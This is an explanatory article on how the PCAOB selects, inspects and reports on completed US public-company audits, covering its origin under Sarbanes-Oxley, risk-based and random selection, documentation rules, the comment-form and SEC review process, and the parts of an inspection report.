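# PCAOB inspections of completed audits as a measure of hidden professional error

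## Audits, hidden quality and the creation of the PCAOB

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a nonprofit corporation that oversees the firms auditing public companies in the United States. Congress created it in the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, after a run of accounting scandals, and placed it under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets. The board registers audit firms, writes the standards for their work and can punish breaches. Its staff also inspect audits that firms have finished and signed, and judge whether the auditors had enough evidence for the opinions they signed. In 2024 they inspected 171 firms and reviewed parts of more than 800 audits, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025).

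In the board's vocabulary, an *issuer* is a company that has registered its securities with the SEC and must have its accounts audited; "public company" means the same thing here. An *engagement* is one firm's audit of one issuer for one year. The *workpapers* are the firm's record of the procedures it performed, the evidence it obtained and the conclusions it drew during that engagement.

### What an audit opinion promises

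A company's managers prepare its financial statements. The auditor then gives an opinion on whether those statements, taken as a whole, present a fair picture "in all material respects", meaning that they are free of errors or frauds big enough to matter to the people relying on them. The PCAOB's *AS 1000* (2024), which sets out an auditor's general duties, requires the auditor to obtain "reasonable assurance" of this, a level of assurance that is high but not absolute. The idea is older than the board. AS 1000 replaced a group of standards that the accounting profession had written for itself and the board had taken over in 2003 (PCAOB, 2024).

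Auditing standards tend not to put a number on a "high" level of assurance, though *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) notes that a 5% risk of a wrong opinion is a common rule of thumb. Auditors usually break that risk into three parts: the chance that an error gets into the accounts (inherent risk), the chance that the company's own controls miss it (control risk), and the chance that the auditor misses it too (detection risk). Multiplied together, they give the overall audit risk. If inherent risk is 50% and control risk is 40%, an error reaches the auditor 20% of the time, and the auditor can miss one error in four and still keep the overall risk at 5%. If an error reaches the auditor only 5% of the time, the overall risk would be no higher than 5% even if the auditor did no work.

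AS 1000 does not permit that. An auditor should give a clean ("unqualified") opinion only after performing the audit under the board's standards and obtaining sufficient appropriate audit evidence, meaning enough relevant and reliable evidence to support the conclusion. An auditor who gives a clean opinion is therefore making one claim about the accounts and another about the audit work. The claim about the accounts can be true even when the claim about the work is false, and PCAOB inspections mainly test the claim about the work.

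In some audits, the auditor also gives an opinion on the company's internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), the company's own checks against misstatement. The auditor looks for material weaknesses in those checks as of a stated date. Before Sarbanes-Oxley, auditors only had to consider a company's controls, as the PCAOB told a House subcommittee in June 2004. The Act required them to examine the controls in detail and report on whether they worked. A company can get a clean opinion on its accounts and an adverse opinion on its controls in the same year, because weak controls make errors more likely but not certain.

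### Why a buyer cannot tell a good audit from a bad one

Doxey and colleagues describe a thought experiment that critics of outcome-based measures often use. Auditor A does almost no work and issues a boilerplate clean opinion. Auditor B follows every standard, conducts a thorough audit and also issues a clean opinion. Material misstatements are fairly rare in public companies' accounts, so both opinions are very probably correct, and readers could not tell from them which auditor had done the work properly.

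Outcomes are a poor guide to the quality of an auditor's work. In an invented example, 4 of every 100 sets of accounts reach the auditor with a material misstatement. An auditor who signs all 100 without reading them gives 96 correct opinions. An auditor who finds three of the four misstatements and gets them corrected gives 99. The second auditor has done far better work, but an investor who holds shares in one or two of the 100 companies will most likely never see a difference.

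All this assumes that most accounts are sound, which is hard to verify because statistics on misstatements leave out those that nobody discovers. Doxey and colleagues review several attempts to estimate the hidden part. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied former clients of the audit firm Arthur Andersen, which came under unusually close scrutiny after the firm collapsed in 2002. They inferred that before Sarbanes-Oxley 41% of companies were materially misstating their accounts and 10% were committing securities fraud. Cade, Gunn and Vandenberg surveyed executives anonymously, and none admitted to financial statement fraud in the past five years when asked directly. The researchers also used a list experiment, in which respondents report only how many statements on a list are true of them, without saying which ones. That produced an estimate of 12.4%, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.2%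 to 23.6%. Doxey and colleagues think that nobody can determine the exact figure and that undetected misreporting is probably infrequent. Their optimism is open to dispute, but the thought experiment hardly depends on it, because even if 41% of accounts were misstated, an auditor who did nothing would be right more often than wrong.

Economists call services like audits *credence goods*. Buyers can judge the quality of a search good before paying and of an experience good by using it, but they often cannot verify the quality of a credence good even afterwards, and have to trust a seller who knows more. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) trace the term to Darby and Karni in 1973. Car repair is the standard example, because the mechanic both says what is wrong and fixes it, and a car that runs afterwards might have run anyway. In theory, such a seller may be tempted to do too little work, to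 do more than the job needs, or to charge for more than was delivered.

Some evidence on fees suggests that audits behave this way. Aobdia, Siddiqui and Vinelli (2021), in *Heterogeneity in Expertise in a Credence Goods Setting*, studied the US audits of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). Clients paid more for a partner who specialised in their industry, even when the audit was simple. But specialist partners were associated with fewer restatements (corrections of accounts already published) only on difficult audits. This fits a market in which clients pay for expertise they may not need because they cannot tell how hard their own audit is. The evidence is limited, because these findings are associations and restatements reflect only the errors that came to light.

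The problem is worse because the audited company pays for the opinion that investors rely on. US law gives the job of hiring and overseeing the auditor to the audit committee, a group of independent directors, to put some distance between the auditor and the managers whose accounts are being audited. Doxey and colleagues gave 17 audit committee members 12 choices, each between two hypothetical audit teams that differed on six attributes. The teams' record of correct opinions weighed most, but how well a team communicated with management and the committee weighed almost as much, and the difference was not statistically significant. The sample was small, but the more interesting problem is that the experimenters told participants each team's accuracy record (10 out of 10, say, or 6 out of 10). A real committee learns that an opinion was wrong only if the error surfaces, though it can observe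 how well the auditor communicates at every meeting.

### Peer review before 2002

Until 2002 the profession dealt with this problem itself. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, ran a peer review programme in which audit firms examined one another every three years. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) summarises the research on it. A firm could ask the AICPA to appoint a review team, go to a private association of accounting firms, or choose another audit firm. Reviewers interviewed staff and checked a sample of working papers, but they were assessing the firm's quality control system, meaning its policies and checks for keeping audits up to standard. They gave a single opinion on the whole firm, in one of four grades from clean to adverse.

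Reviewers rarely gave the lowest grades. James Doty, then chairman of the PCAOB, pointed out in 2011 that in 25 years the system never issued an adverse or qualified report on a major accounting firm. Doty had reason to make the old regime look bad, but a review that every large firm always passes gives investors no way to tell those firms apart. The Public Oversight Board, which supervised the profession's self-regulation, also criticized the system in 2002. The audit firms controlled the board's funding and had once cut it off to restrict the board's activities. Disciplinary investigators could not compel testimony, and they put cases on hold during litigation, which could take years.

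One advantage of peer review was that the reviewers were practising auditors. An outside regulator's staff might not be, and could easily know less about current practice. DeFond, quoted by Gipper and colleagues, describes the later move to an outside regulator as giving up expertise to gain independence. The AICPA forbade pairs of firms to review each other, and Hilary and Lennox found no such pairs in their sample. The main weakness was that every reviewer belonged to the same small profession as the firms under review and would be reviewed in turn.

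Then Enron and WorldCom collapsed amid accounting scandals. Arthur Andersen, which had audited both, collapsed as well. The members of the Public Oversight Board resigned together in January 2002 to protest an SEC plan for a new private oversight body, and the board dissolved at the end of March. Sarbanes-Oxley became law on 30 July.

### The duty to inspect

The act took oversight away from the profession. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's five members, exactly two of whom must be certified public accountants. Most of the board's money comes from fees on issuers, so audit firms cannot cut off its funding. The board employs its own inspectors, many of whom are former auditors, but none may still be practising.

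Section 104 of the act, codified in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, requires a continuing programme of inspections. The board must inspect firms that regularly provide audit reports for more than 100 issuers every year, and those that do so for 100 or fewer at least once every three years. It may adjust these schedules by rule, and it can order special inspections on its own initiative or at the SEC's request. Each inspection must cover the firm's quality control system and engagements chosen by the board. In 2004 eight US firms exceeded the 100-issuer threshold, ranging from PricewaterhouseCoopers, with 3,234 public company clients, to McGladrey & Pullen, with 114. In 2024 the PCAOB inspected 14 firms on the annual cycle: six that belong to global networks (the Big Four, BDO and Grant Thornton) and eight outside those networks.

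The PCAOB started in 2003 with limited inspections of the Big Four, which took part voluntarily, and moved to full inspections the next year. The early inspections convinced it that reading a firm's policies was not enough. It told the House subcommittee that each of the four firms had volumes of policies, but that it could judge whether a firm was doing good audits only by reviewing individual engagements. For 2004 it planned to review more than 500 Big Four audits, about 5% of those firms' public company work.

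The law requires the board to publish a written report on every inspection, but criticisms of a firm's quality control system stay confidential if the firm fixes the problems to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. The reports also leave out the names of the companies whose audits the inspectors reviewed, though readers can sometimes identify them when an audit firm has only a handful of clients. In *Market-Based Incentives Audit Quality*, Acito, Amel-Zadeh and colleagues found that the share prices of such identifiable companies rose after a report without deficiencies and fell after one with them. The share prices of companies that nobody could link to a particular result did not react. If investors had already known how good the audits were, the reports should not have moved prices, so this is fairly direct evidence that audit quality was hidden from them.

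It is harder to establish whether the new regime made investors trust accounts more in general, because so much else changed after Enron. Gipper and colleagues measured how strongly share prices moved in response to a given earnings surprise, reasoning that investors react more to numbers they believe. The PCAOB began inspecting different audit firms at different times, so the researchers could compare companies whose auditors had been inspected with companies whose auditors had not. For the large firms, the comparison group was foreign companies listed in the US, whose auditors the board did not inspect at first. For the small firms, it was companies whose auditors had not yet been inspected. In both comparisons, share prices reacted more strongly to earnings news after inspections began, mainly at profitable companies. The staggered timing makes this a good design, though two of the three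 researchers had formal ties to the PCAOB, as a research fellow and an economic adviser. The study measures trust, which could rise without the audits getting any better, and the researchers do not claim that the benefits exceeded the costs.

The legal duty is still in force. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate took the provision out, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and required it to shrink its staff.

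### Review, not re-performance

PCAOB inspectors choose certain parts of an audit, such as revenue, read the workpapers and question the people who did the work. They do not repeat the audit. The PCAOB says its inspections are not designed to cover all of a firm's audits, or to find every deficiency in the ones they do cover.

Suppose an auditor tested a company's revenue by asking forty customers in writing to confirm what they had bought. An inspector would read the file to see how the auditor chose the forty, what they answered, and what the auditor did about those who never replied. The inspector would not repeat the test by writing to the customers again. Inspectors therefore depend mostly on the audit firm's own record of its work, though they may also look at other sources, such as the company's published statements, and in some early inspections they interviewed the head of the audit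 committee.

This dependence on documentation can mislead inspectors. Good work that went unrecorded can look as if it was never done, and a tidy file can make a careless test look better than it was. The board met the first problem almost immediately. Its 2003 inspections left it worried that auditors put too little weight on documentation, and it used what it had learned to write a new documentation standard, which the act required it to do anyway.

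Re-performing an audit would answer a different question from inspecting it. Repeating the work might show that the accounts were right, but not that the auditor had good grounds for saying so on the day of signing, which is what an inspector has to decide. Members of the International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators ask whether the auditor did the work needed to be in a position to catch a misstatement, had there been one. The forum's 2016 statement, which Doxey and colleagues quote, says explicitly that they do not judge an audit by whether the accounts turned out to be misstated.

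## How the PCAOB chooses audits and audit areas to inspect

Before they read anything, PCAOB inspectors choose which of a firm's completed audits to examine and which parts of each audit, which the board calls *focus areas*. Both choices limit what an inspection can find. Inspectors will miss an auditor's poor inventory work at one client if they choose a different client, or if they choose the right client but look only at revenue.

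### Choosing the audits

PCAOB staff select most audits by risk. They look for companies whose accounts seem more likely than others to contain a material misstatement, and they consider industry, market value, economic trends and the results of earlier inspections. For the 2024 inspections, the kinds of client they named included regional banks and mutual funds with "Level 3" investments, whose value has to be estimated because they have no readily available market price. They also named companies involved in mergers, technology companies with complex revenue, owners of assets that might have lost value (such as commercial property debt) and companies with material holdings of digital assets.

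Accounting for revenue is often complicated. A software company, for example, might sell a licence, installation and three years of support for a single price. It then has to decide how much of the price belongs to each part and in which year it earned each amount. Most items on the staff's list involve a similar judgement by managers, who usually have an interest in the result. The auditor has to test that judgement as well as check the records.

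The PCAOB's priorities change from year to year. For 2025 it emphasised the financial, real estate and information technology sectors, along with companies that had supply chain problems or were making acquisitions. According to a law firm's summary, King & Spalding's *PCAOB Staff Outline 2025 Inspection Priorities* (2025), some of the reasons were that banks held loans and securities exposed to commercial property and that the pandemic's long-term effect on property values was still uncertain.

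Inspectors choose a smaller number of audits at random. The PCAOB says it does this to make its selections unpredictable. The random selections are also useful for estimating the overall quality of a firm's audits, although the PCAOB does not present them that way.

The target team, a group of inspectors who examine a current topic at several firms, makes a few more selections. In 2024 their topics included biotech startups, first-year audits by a new auditor, and how auditors assessed companies' use of artificial intelligence. In 2025 they looked at work that firms sent to offshore service centres, and at audits in which the firm did part of the work for another firm that was the lead auditor.

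The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) gives the number of audits inspectors chose by each method, as do the board's matching reports on Ernst & Young LLP, KPMG LLP, PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP and BDO USA, P.C.

| Firm | By risk | At random | By the target team | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 48 | 12 | 4 | 64 |
| EY | 48 | 12 | 4 | 64 |
| KPMG | 48 | 12 | 4 | 64 |
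| PwC | 48 | 12 | 4 | 64 |
| BDO | 22 | 6 | 1 | 29 |

Inspectors also reviewed 27 audits at Grant Thornton, as Ho and Flook report in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026). Across the five firms in the table, they chose about three-quarters of the audits based on risk and just under a fifth at random. The mix was similar across all annually inspected firms from 2022 to 2024, when 74% to 78% of selections were based on risk and 16% to 21% were random.

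The identical rows for the Big Four suggest that the PCAOB sets a quota for each firm and uses risk mainly to decide which of the firm's audits will fill it. The risk-based counts also rose together in 2024, from 42 or 43 to 48 at each firm, when the staff selected more audits at annually inspected firms because they saw more risk in certain industries. If one firm had much riskier clients than the other three, these counts would not show it.

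The PCAOB does not select audits at random at every firm. In its 2025 report on Ernst & Young Limited Corp., EY's firm in Panama, the PCAOB (2026) describes only a risk-based method, which inspectors used to pick three audits.

### Choosing the focus areas

Within each audit, inspectors generally examine areas that are complex, that matter most to the accounts, or where auditors have repeatedly fallen short. In 2024 they also considered whether the auditor had relied on other auditors' work, whether the company might fail soon (the "going concern" question), and which matters the auditor had identified in its report as especially difficult.

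According to the Deloitte report, inspectors examined revenue and related accounts in 51 of the 64 audits, inventory in 22, goodwill and other intangible assets in 15, long-lived assets such as plant and equipment in 10, and business combinations (the purchase of other companies) in nine. Revenue was also the area inspectors examined most often at the other four firms in the table. Across the five firms, the share of audits in which they examined it ranged from about two thirds at EY to four fifths at Deloitte.

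These counts depend on the companies' accounts and transactions as well as on what inspectors wanted to examine. Almost every company has revenue, but only some have bought another company, so nine reviews of business combinations may cover a large share of the Deloitte clients in the sample that had made acquisitions. The number of Deloitte audits in which inspectors reviewed inventory also varied from year to year, from 20 in 2023 to 12 in 2024 and 22 in 2025.

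The PCAOB's tables of audit areas don't list accounting estimates separately, but most of the areas they do list involve estimates. Auditors have to test forecasts of an acquired business's performance when they examine goodwill, and the values that managers put on what they bought when they examine a business combination. Even revenue can depend on an estimated selling price. The PCAOB says it picked the most frequently reviewed areas partly because they may involve complex judgements of this kind. Inspectors therefore examine estimates often, but readers can't work out exactly how often from the Deloitte report. It counts the audits in which the firm did not sufficiently test an estimate (there was one in 2025), but not those in which inspectors looked at estimates and found nothing wrong.

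Inspectors reviewed these five areas 107 times across 64 audits, an average of fewer than two per audit. The true average is higher because the tables leave out some less common areas, but inspectors still see only a small part of most audits. A large company's accounts also contain debt, leases, taxes, payroll and much else.

Each year inspectors also pick a few "non-traditional" focus areas. These tend to be parts of an audit that inspectors have seldom reviewed at that firm, or where the firm's quality control has not drawn recent criticism, and many are fairly routine. In 2024 inspectors found a deficiency in 10% of the non-traditional areas they reviewed, compared with 15% in 2023 and 14% in 2022, mostly in accruals, debt, equity and expenses. They would have missed these deficiencies if they had reviewed only revenue and acquisitions. The staff expected all of them to go into Part I.A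 of the inspection reports, which covers audits in which the firm lacked sufficient appropriate audit evidence for its opinion.

### Why firms have no say

The PCAOB says in its description of its 2025 procedures that an inspected firm has "no opportunity to limit or influence" the selections. A firm that could influence them would steer inspectors towards its best audits, and the findings would then not reflect its usual work.

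Advance knowledge of which audits will be inspected could do nearly as much damage. A firm could put its strongest people on those audits and leave the others as they were. Even if it found out after signing the audit report, it could still clean up the workpapers, which is why it was so serious that people at KPMG obtained confidential lists of planned inspections. Auditors have traditionally had 45 days after releasing their report to assemble the final workpapers. The PCAOB is phasing in a 14-day limit, partly to leave less time for improper changes.

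Random selection helps because even a firm that perfectly understands how the PCAOB views risk cannot predict which audits will be chosen this way. The non-traditional focus areas similarly make it harder to predict which parts of an audit inspectors will review. Inspectors usually review a firm's most recent work, but they sometimes go back to an earlier year so that an audit can still be inspected after one inspection season has passed.

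Auditors can easily predict much of what the PCAOB will inspect. The board announces its priority sectors before inspections begin, and auditors can guess that inspectors will probably review the audit work on revenue. The board announces its priorities because it wants auditors to do better work in those areas. The risk is that auditors improve that work and neglect the areas inspectors rarely review.

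### The case for choosing by risk

The practical argument for risk-based selection is that inspectors are scarce, and time spent on a simple audit of a stable company leaves them less for the audit of a bank with doubtful property loans. Inspections are by far the largest part of the PCAOB's operation, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog, so it would be hard to cut the board's budget and staff without affecting them.

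Inspectors should also find more problems by selecting audits based on risk, and in some years they clearly do. PCAOB staff expected about 37% of the 2024 risk-based selections to appear in Part I.A, compared with about 19% of the random ones. At the Big Four in 2025, 19 of the 192 risk-based selections (about 10%) appeared in Part I.A, compared with one of the 64 audits (under 2%) chosen at random or through the target team.

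But in 2023 the advantage almost disappeared, with the staff reporting figures of 40% for risk-based selections and 39% for random ones. At Deloitte, 9 of the 42 risk-based selections were in Part I.A, as were 3 of the 14 others, the same proportion. The numbers of random selections are small enough for chance to move these figures a lot, so 2023 does not prove that the PCAOB is bad at spotting risk, but it makes it hard to assume that a risk-based selection is much more likely to uncover a failure than a random one.

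The argument from harm is stronger because it would apply even if both methods found failures equally often. An unsupported opinion on a large bank can hurt far more investors than one on a small manufacturer, so it makes sense for the bank's auditor to expect an inspection and work accordingly. The Big Four audit about 80% of the market value of listed US companies, and Ho and Flook give this as the reason these firms receive more scrutiny than BDO and Grant Thornton. The deterrent is weaker for a partner with small, uncomplicated clients, who mainly has to worry about random selections.

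### The complaint that the sample is unrepresentative

Audit firms object to readers treating inspection results as a grade for the whole firm. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) argues for the profession that the findings are useful information about compliance but not a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

The PCAOB agrees with much of this. It says in the Deloitte report that its selections are not a representative sample of the firm's audits, and that results are not necessarily comparable between firms or from one year to the next. It also says that an inspection report is not a "balanced report card". The firms are therefore right about the sample, but how much anyone can learn from it remains in dispute.

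The two stages of selection can bias the results in opposite directions. Choosing risky audits tends to make a firm look worse than it is, if the PCAOB has judged the risk well. Reading only a few parts of each audit makes the firm look better, since deficiencies elsewhere in the file go uncounted. The random selections make it partly possible to correct for the choice of audits, but that correction would not account for deficiencies in the unread parts of each file.

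The complaint also applies to good results, which cannot fully vindicate a firm if the sample is not a fair basis for condemning one. After its 2025 inspection, EY told Ho and Flook, perhaps correctly, that its results were its best ever and a "direct result" of a $1 billion investment in technology and talent.

### Selecting audits from firms' own risk assessments

The PCAOB may soon change how it decides which audits are risky. On 29 April 2026 its chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, told an advisory group that inspectors should use each firm's internal assessments to identify risky clients and the parts of their accounts that need more scrutiny. He called modernising inspections the board's "No. 1 priority" and said the change could let the PCAOB inspect more audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026).

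In May the PCAOB (2026) announced an advisory group, the Inspections Modernization Council, and invited investors, academics, other regulators and practising auditors to take part. EY (2026), one of the inspected firms, recommended modernising inspections as one of three priorities in a letter to the board that month. By the summer the council was discussing what the PCAOB (2026) called a "QC-informed inspection approach", QC being quality control. In slides for those discussions, PCAOB staff proposed to start from a firm's own risk assessment and quality control documents when choosing which of its quality controls to evaluate, and to select both controls and audits by risk. The staff said inspectors would still carry out the reviews of individual engagements that Sarbanes-Oxley requires.

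This information is useful because the firm knows things that an outsider cannot easily see, such as which clients' managers argue over every adjustment and which engagement teams are short of experienced staff. PCAOB inspectors already look at some of these records. They may review the system a firm uses to rate its clients' risk and compare their own findings with those of the firm's internal inspections. They currently do this mostly to check whether the firm's assessments are sound. Under Logothetis's proposal, they would also use those assessments to decide what to inspect.

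This would give the firm indirect influence over the selection, even if nobody there ever saw the list. A firm could rate a troublesome client as low risk to keep inspectors away. An honest mistake may be more likely, and harder to catch. Some audits go wrong because the auditor did not notice that the client was risky, and the firm's low risk ratings would make inspectors less likely to choose those audits. Firms might also become less candid in their internal assessments once a high rating made an inspection more likely.

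The ratings can still be useful if the PCAOB keeps its own view of risk and continues to choose some audits at random. Inspectors could use the random selections to test the ratings. If they found serious deficiencies as often in audits that a firm had rated low risk as in those it had rated high risk, they would know not to rely on that firm's ratings.

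## From workpapers to a published finding

In 2025 PCAOB inspectors reviewed Deloitte's audit of a company in the materials sector, which includes chemical makers and mining companies. In its report on Deloitte, the PCAOB calls the company only "Issuer B" and describes the problem with the audit of its revenue in two sentences. The exchanges between Deloitte and the inspectors are confidential, but inspections follow a standard sequence, so we can trace how a problem like this one gets from an audit file into a public report.

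### An untested discount report

Issuer B gave its customers discounts and recorded revenue after deducting them. A company that sells goods for $100 and gives back $10 has revenue of $90, so leaving out a discount overstates revenue. Deloitte had identified revenue as a fraud risk. To test one of the discount programmes, the auditors used a report the company had produced, but they did not test the report's accuracy or the company's controls over that accuracy.

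Suppose customers had earned $12 million in discounts, but the company's report and its books both showed only $8 million. An auditor who compared the two would find that they matched, even though revenue was $4 million too high. The comparison is useful only if someone has checked the report against other evidence, such as contracts or the credits that customers received. This check is especially important where there is a fraud risk, because a manager who wanted to inflate revenue might be able to change both the report and the books.

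The inspectors found another problem in the same audit. Companies estimate how much of the money customers owe them will go unpaid, and the auditor has to test that estimate. For some of the money owed to Issuer B, Deloitte made its own estimate and compared it with the company's. Deloitte had no reasonable basis for the assumptions behind its estimate, so even a close match would have been little evidence that the company's estimate was sound.

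The PCAOB concluded that Deloitte did not have enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts when it signed. The discount report may still have been accurate. Readers might reasonably ask whether a gap in the testing of one discount programme should make a whole opinion "unsupported". The PCAOB did not publish the size of the programme, so readers cannot judge how much revenue was at stake.

Other findings from 2025 involve different kinds of mistake. At a consumer goods company, Deloitte did not test any controls over the prices used to record revenue in certain business units. Auditors may test fewer transactions when they have evidence that a company's controls work, and Deloitte had assumed they did when it chose its sample size for one of the units. Without evidence for that assumption, the sample was too small. The omission therefore left gaps in both the audit of the controls and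 the audit of the accounts.

According to the PCAOB, when PwC audited a financial company, it tested a selection of contract amendments by looking at customer payments. Every payment had arrived before the amendment took effect, but PwC did not evaluate whether the customers had been paying for services under the amended contracts.

### What has to be in the file

Inspectors can find gaps like these because auditors have to keep detailed records. *AS 1215*, the PCAOB's documentation standard, requires workpapers to contain enough information for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the engagement to understand what the team did, when and how extensively they did it, what they found and what they concluded. An inspector is in much the same position as that auditor. The file must also identify who did the work and who reviewed it, with dates.

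Some of the documentation requirements are very specific. An auditor who tests a sample of invoices must record which ones, for example by noting that the sample started at invoice 452 and took every 40th invoice after that. Work that involves more judgement, such as testing an estimate, needs fuller documentation. Auditors must also keep information that contradicts their final conclusions on significant issues, and record disagreements within the team about important matters. Otherwise a file could contain only the evidence that supported the opinion, and an inspector would be unlikely to notice what the auditors had dismissed.

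The auditor must finish all necessary work and obtain the evidence before releasing the audit report. The time allowed afterwards is only for assembling the final file. For firms that issued audit reports for more than 100 issuers in 2024, the new 14-day limit applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024. Other firms have an extra year. For companies with calendar financial years, the large firms therefore first had to meet the new deadline on audits of the 2025 accounts, and smaller firms will first have to do so for the 2026 accounts. Most audits in the 2025 inspections covered years ending in 2024, so the old 45-day limit still applied to them.

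The PCAOB wanted the shorter limit partly so that it could start inspections sooner after an audit ended, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly*. Once the file closes, auditors can add to it but cannot remove anything. Each addition must show the date, the name of the person who prepared it and the reason for adding it. The firm must keep the file for at least seven years.

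These rules matter most when an auditor claims to have done work that the file does not show. After the file has closed, the auditor must demonstrate with "persuasive other evidence" that the work was sufficient. An oral explanation can clarify other written evidence, but it is not enough on its own. If a member of Deloitte's team had told inspectors that they remembered checking the discount report against customer contracts, that would not have been enough, but copies of the contracts with the auditor's notes on them might have been.

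If the auditor can prove that the work was done, the remaining problem is poor documentation, and the auditor considers what to add to the file. Otherwise, the auditor must follow a separate standard on omitted procedures. This can be harsh on an auditor who did good work and recorded it badly, but if inspectors accepted unsupported recollections, they would have trouble telling that auditor from one who never did the work.

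### From a question to a comment form

The inspectors read the workpapers and interview the engagement team once the firm knows which audits they have chosen. If they suspect a deficiency, they discuss it with the firm and may look at more documents, according to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*. This can resolve the concern if, for example, they find that a test they thought was missing is in another part of the file.

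If the inspectors still see a potential deficiency, they send the firm a *comment form*, a written statement of the problem. The firm may reply in writing, and the PCAOB then considers whether the matter belongs in the inspection report. King & Spalding, a law firm that represents audit firms, advises them in *Challenging PCAOB Inspection Findings* (2026) to object at this stage if they disagree, so that their position is consistent if they challenge the finding later.

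Published deficiency rates can include audits that have received a comment form but do not yet have a finding. When PCAOB staff released their 2024 rates in March 2025, some inspection reports were still unfinished. The staff counted audits with comment forms that they expected to lead to Part I.A findings, and labelled the affected figures as estimates.

### The draft report and the Board's decision

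The U.S. Code requires the PCAOB to let a firm review and respond to a draft of its inspection report before the report is published, and the board's rules give the firm 30 days to do so. The firm can object to any finding on the grounds that the inspection staff got a fact wrong or read a standard too strictly. The board then decides whether to revise the draft, do more inspection work or leave the finding as it is.

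The law also requires the board to attach the firm's response to the final report, after removing confidential information. But if the board drops a finding or corrects an error because of the firm's response, it routinely agrees to keep the relevant part of the response confidential, so the public has little chance of seeing the objections that worked. In the 2025 report on PwC, a notice that the board had granted confidential treatment replaces part of the firm's response.

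There is a good argument for withholding a firm's rebuttal of a finding that the board has abandoned, since publishing the rebuttal would also reveal the finding. But outsiders then cannot tell how often the board overrules its inspectors, or whether it does so for good reasons.

### Taking a finding to the SEC

A firm that still disagrees with a finding after the board issues its final report can ask the SEC to review the finding. Section 104 of Sarbanes-Oxley gives firms this right, and the SEC (2010) set out the procedure in Rule 140, which took effect in September 2010. The firm must normally have objected to the finding in writing when it saw the draft, but it can also challenge a finding that first appeared in the final report.

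The firm has 30 days to ask the SEC for a review, and the SEC has another 30 to decide whether to take the case. If it does, the PCAOB has 15 days to respond. The SEC should reach a decision within 75 days of accepting the case, unless it has good cause to take longer. If each step took the full time allowed, the decision would come about four and a half months after the firm received the final report. The statute bars the firm from challenging that decision in court through the usual routes.

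The SEC can reject or change a finding if it is "arbitrary and capricious" or otherwise inconsistent with the act. In practice, it isn't enough for a firm to show that the SEC might have judged the audit differently. Officials in the SEC's accounting office have called this standard a "high hurdle", according to King & Spalding.

A request for review normally delays publication of the disputed finding, and the PCAOB publishes the rest of the report with that part blacked out. Lawyers at King & Spalding describe several recent examples. In some, the board later released the full text, which could mean that the SEC had upheld the finding or had told the board to revise it first. In another, the board reissued a report dated December 2025 with the passage still hidden but removed the wording about a pending review. The lawyers infer that the audit firm won, which may be right, but neither the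 board's notice nor the report gives the SEC's decision.

King & Spalding recommend that firms also ask the SEC to remove any sign that a passage is missing, so that clients do not ask what it contained. This would protect a firm from suspicion over a finding the SEC had rejected, but it would also remove one of the few clues readers have about how often firms use the procedure successfully.

### How to read the final report

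The PCAOB divides an inspection report into parts according to the kind of problem. In the speech *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*, a board member said that the board decided early on to put only the most serious categories of deficiency in the public portion. Its reports now include a wider range. The examples below come from the 2025 report on Deloitte.

| Part | What it covers | Example | Is it public? |
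|---|---|---|---|
| I.A | The firm lacked sufficient appropriate audit evidence for its opinion when it signed | Deloitte did not test the accuracy of Issuer B's discount report | Yes |
| I.B | Other breaches of PCAOB standards or rules | In one of 61 audits reviewed, Deloitte did not ask the audit committee about fraud risks | Yes |
| I.C | Apparent breaches of the rules on independence from clients | Eight companies' audit committees had not approved certain services in advance | Yes |
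| II | Criticisms of the firm's quality control system | Confidential | Only if the firm does not fix the problem to the board's satisfaction within 12 months |

A Part I.B breach can be as minor as leaving required wording out of an audit report or filing a form late. It may still matter, but it does not mean the auditor lacked evidence for the opinion.

Part I.C is different because much of it comes from the firm's own monitoring, and it is not limited to the audits that inspectors chose. Deloitte reported 110 possible breaches involving 67 issuers over 12 months. They included 34 investments in audit clients, 21 of which involved a member of an audit team. Deloitte told the PCAOB it had concluded that its objectivity was not impaired in any of the cases where it was the lead auditor. The PCAOB had not evaluated the reasons for these breaches and warned against comparing the totals between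 firms. A firm that looks harder for breaches will probably report more.

In Part I.A, the PCAOB separates audits with an incorrect opinion from those with multiple deficiencies or a single deficiency. It applies the "incorrect opinion" label only when the inspection leads to a correction, such as a restatement of the accounts or a revised opinion on the company's controls.

One of PwC's 2025 findings shows how misleading the headings in an inspection report can be. An industrial company had wrongly classified convertible debt as a long-term liability, and PwC had not noticed. The company later restated its accounts, and PwC revised its opinions. But the company had corrected the error for reasons unrelated to the inspection, so the PCAOB listed the audit under "multiple deficiencies" and wrote "None" under "incorrect opinion". A reader who looked only at the headings would miss the restatement,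 which the PCAOB describes in full a few lines further down.

### What the firm has to do next

A firm should not wait for publication to deal with a deficiency. It may need to do the missing audit work, tell the company's managers that the accounts or the report on controls need changing, or take steps to stop people relying on its earlier opinion. At one technology company that PwC audited, the inspection led managers to reconsider a disclosure about revenue from work still to be done under existing contracts. They found an error and corrected the figure in a later filing, without withdrawing the accounts.

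For Issuer B, Deloitte could have tested the discount report later. If the report had proved accurate, investors would have had less reason to worry about that part of the revenue figure. The finding would still have been valid, because it concerned the evidence Deloitte had when it signed its audit opinion. The PCAOB does not disclose whether Deloitte did this testing.

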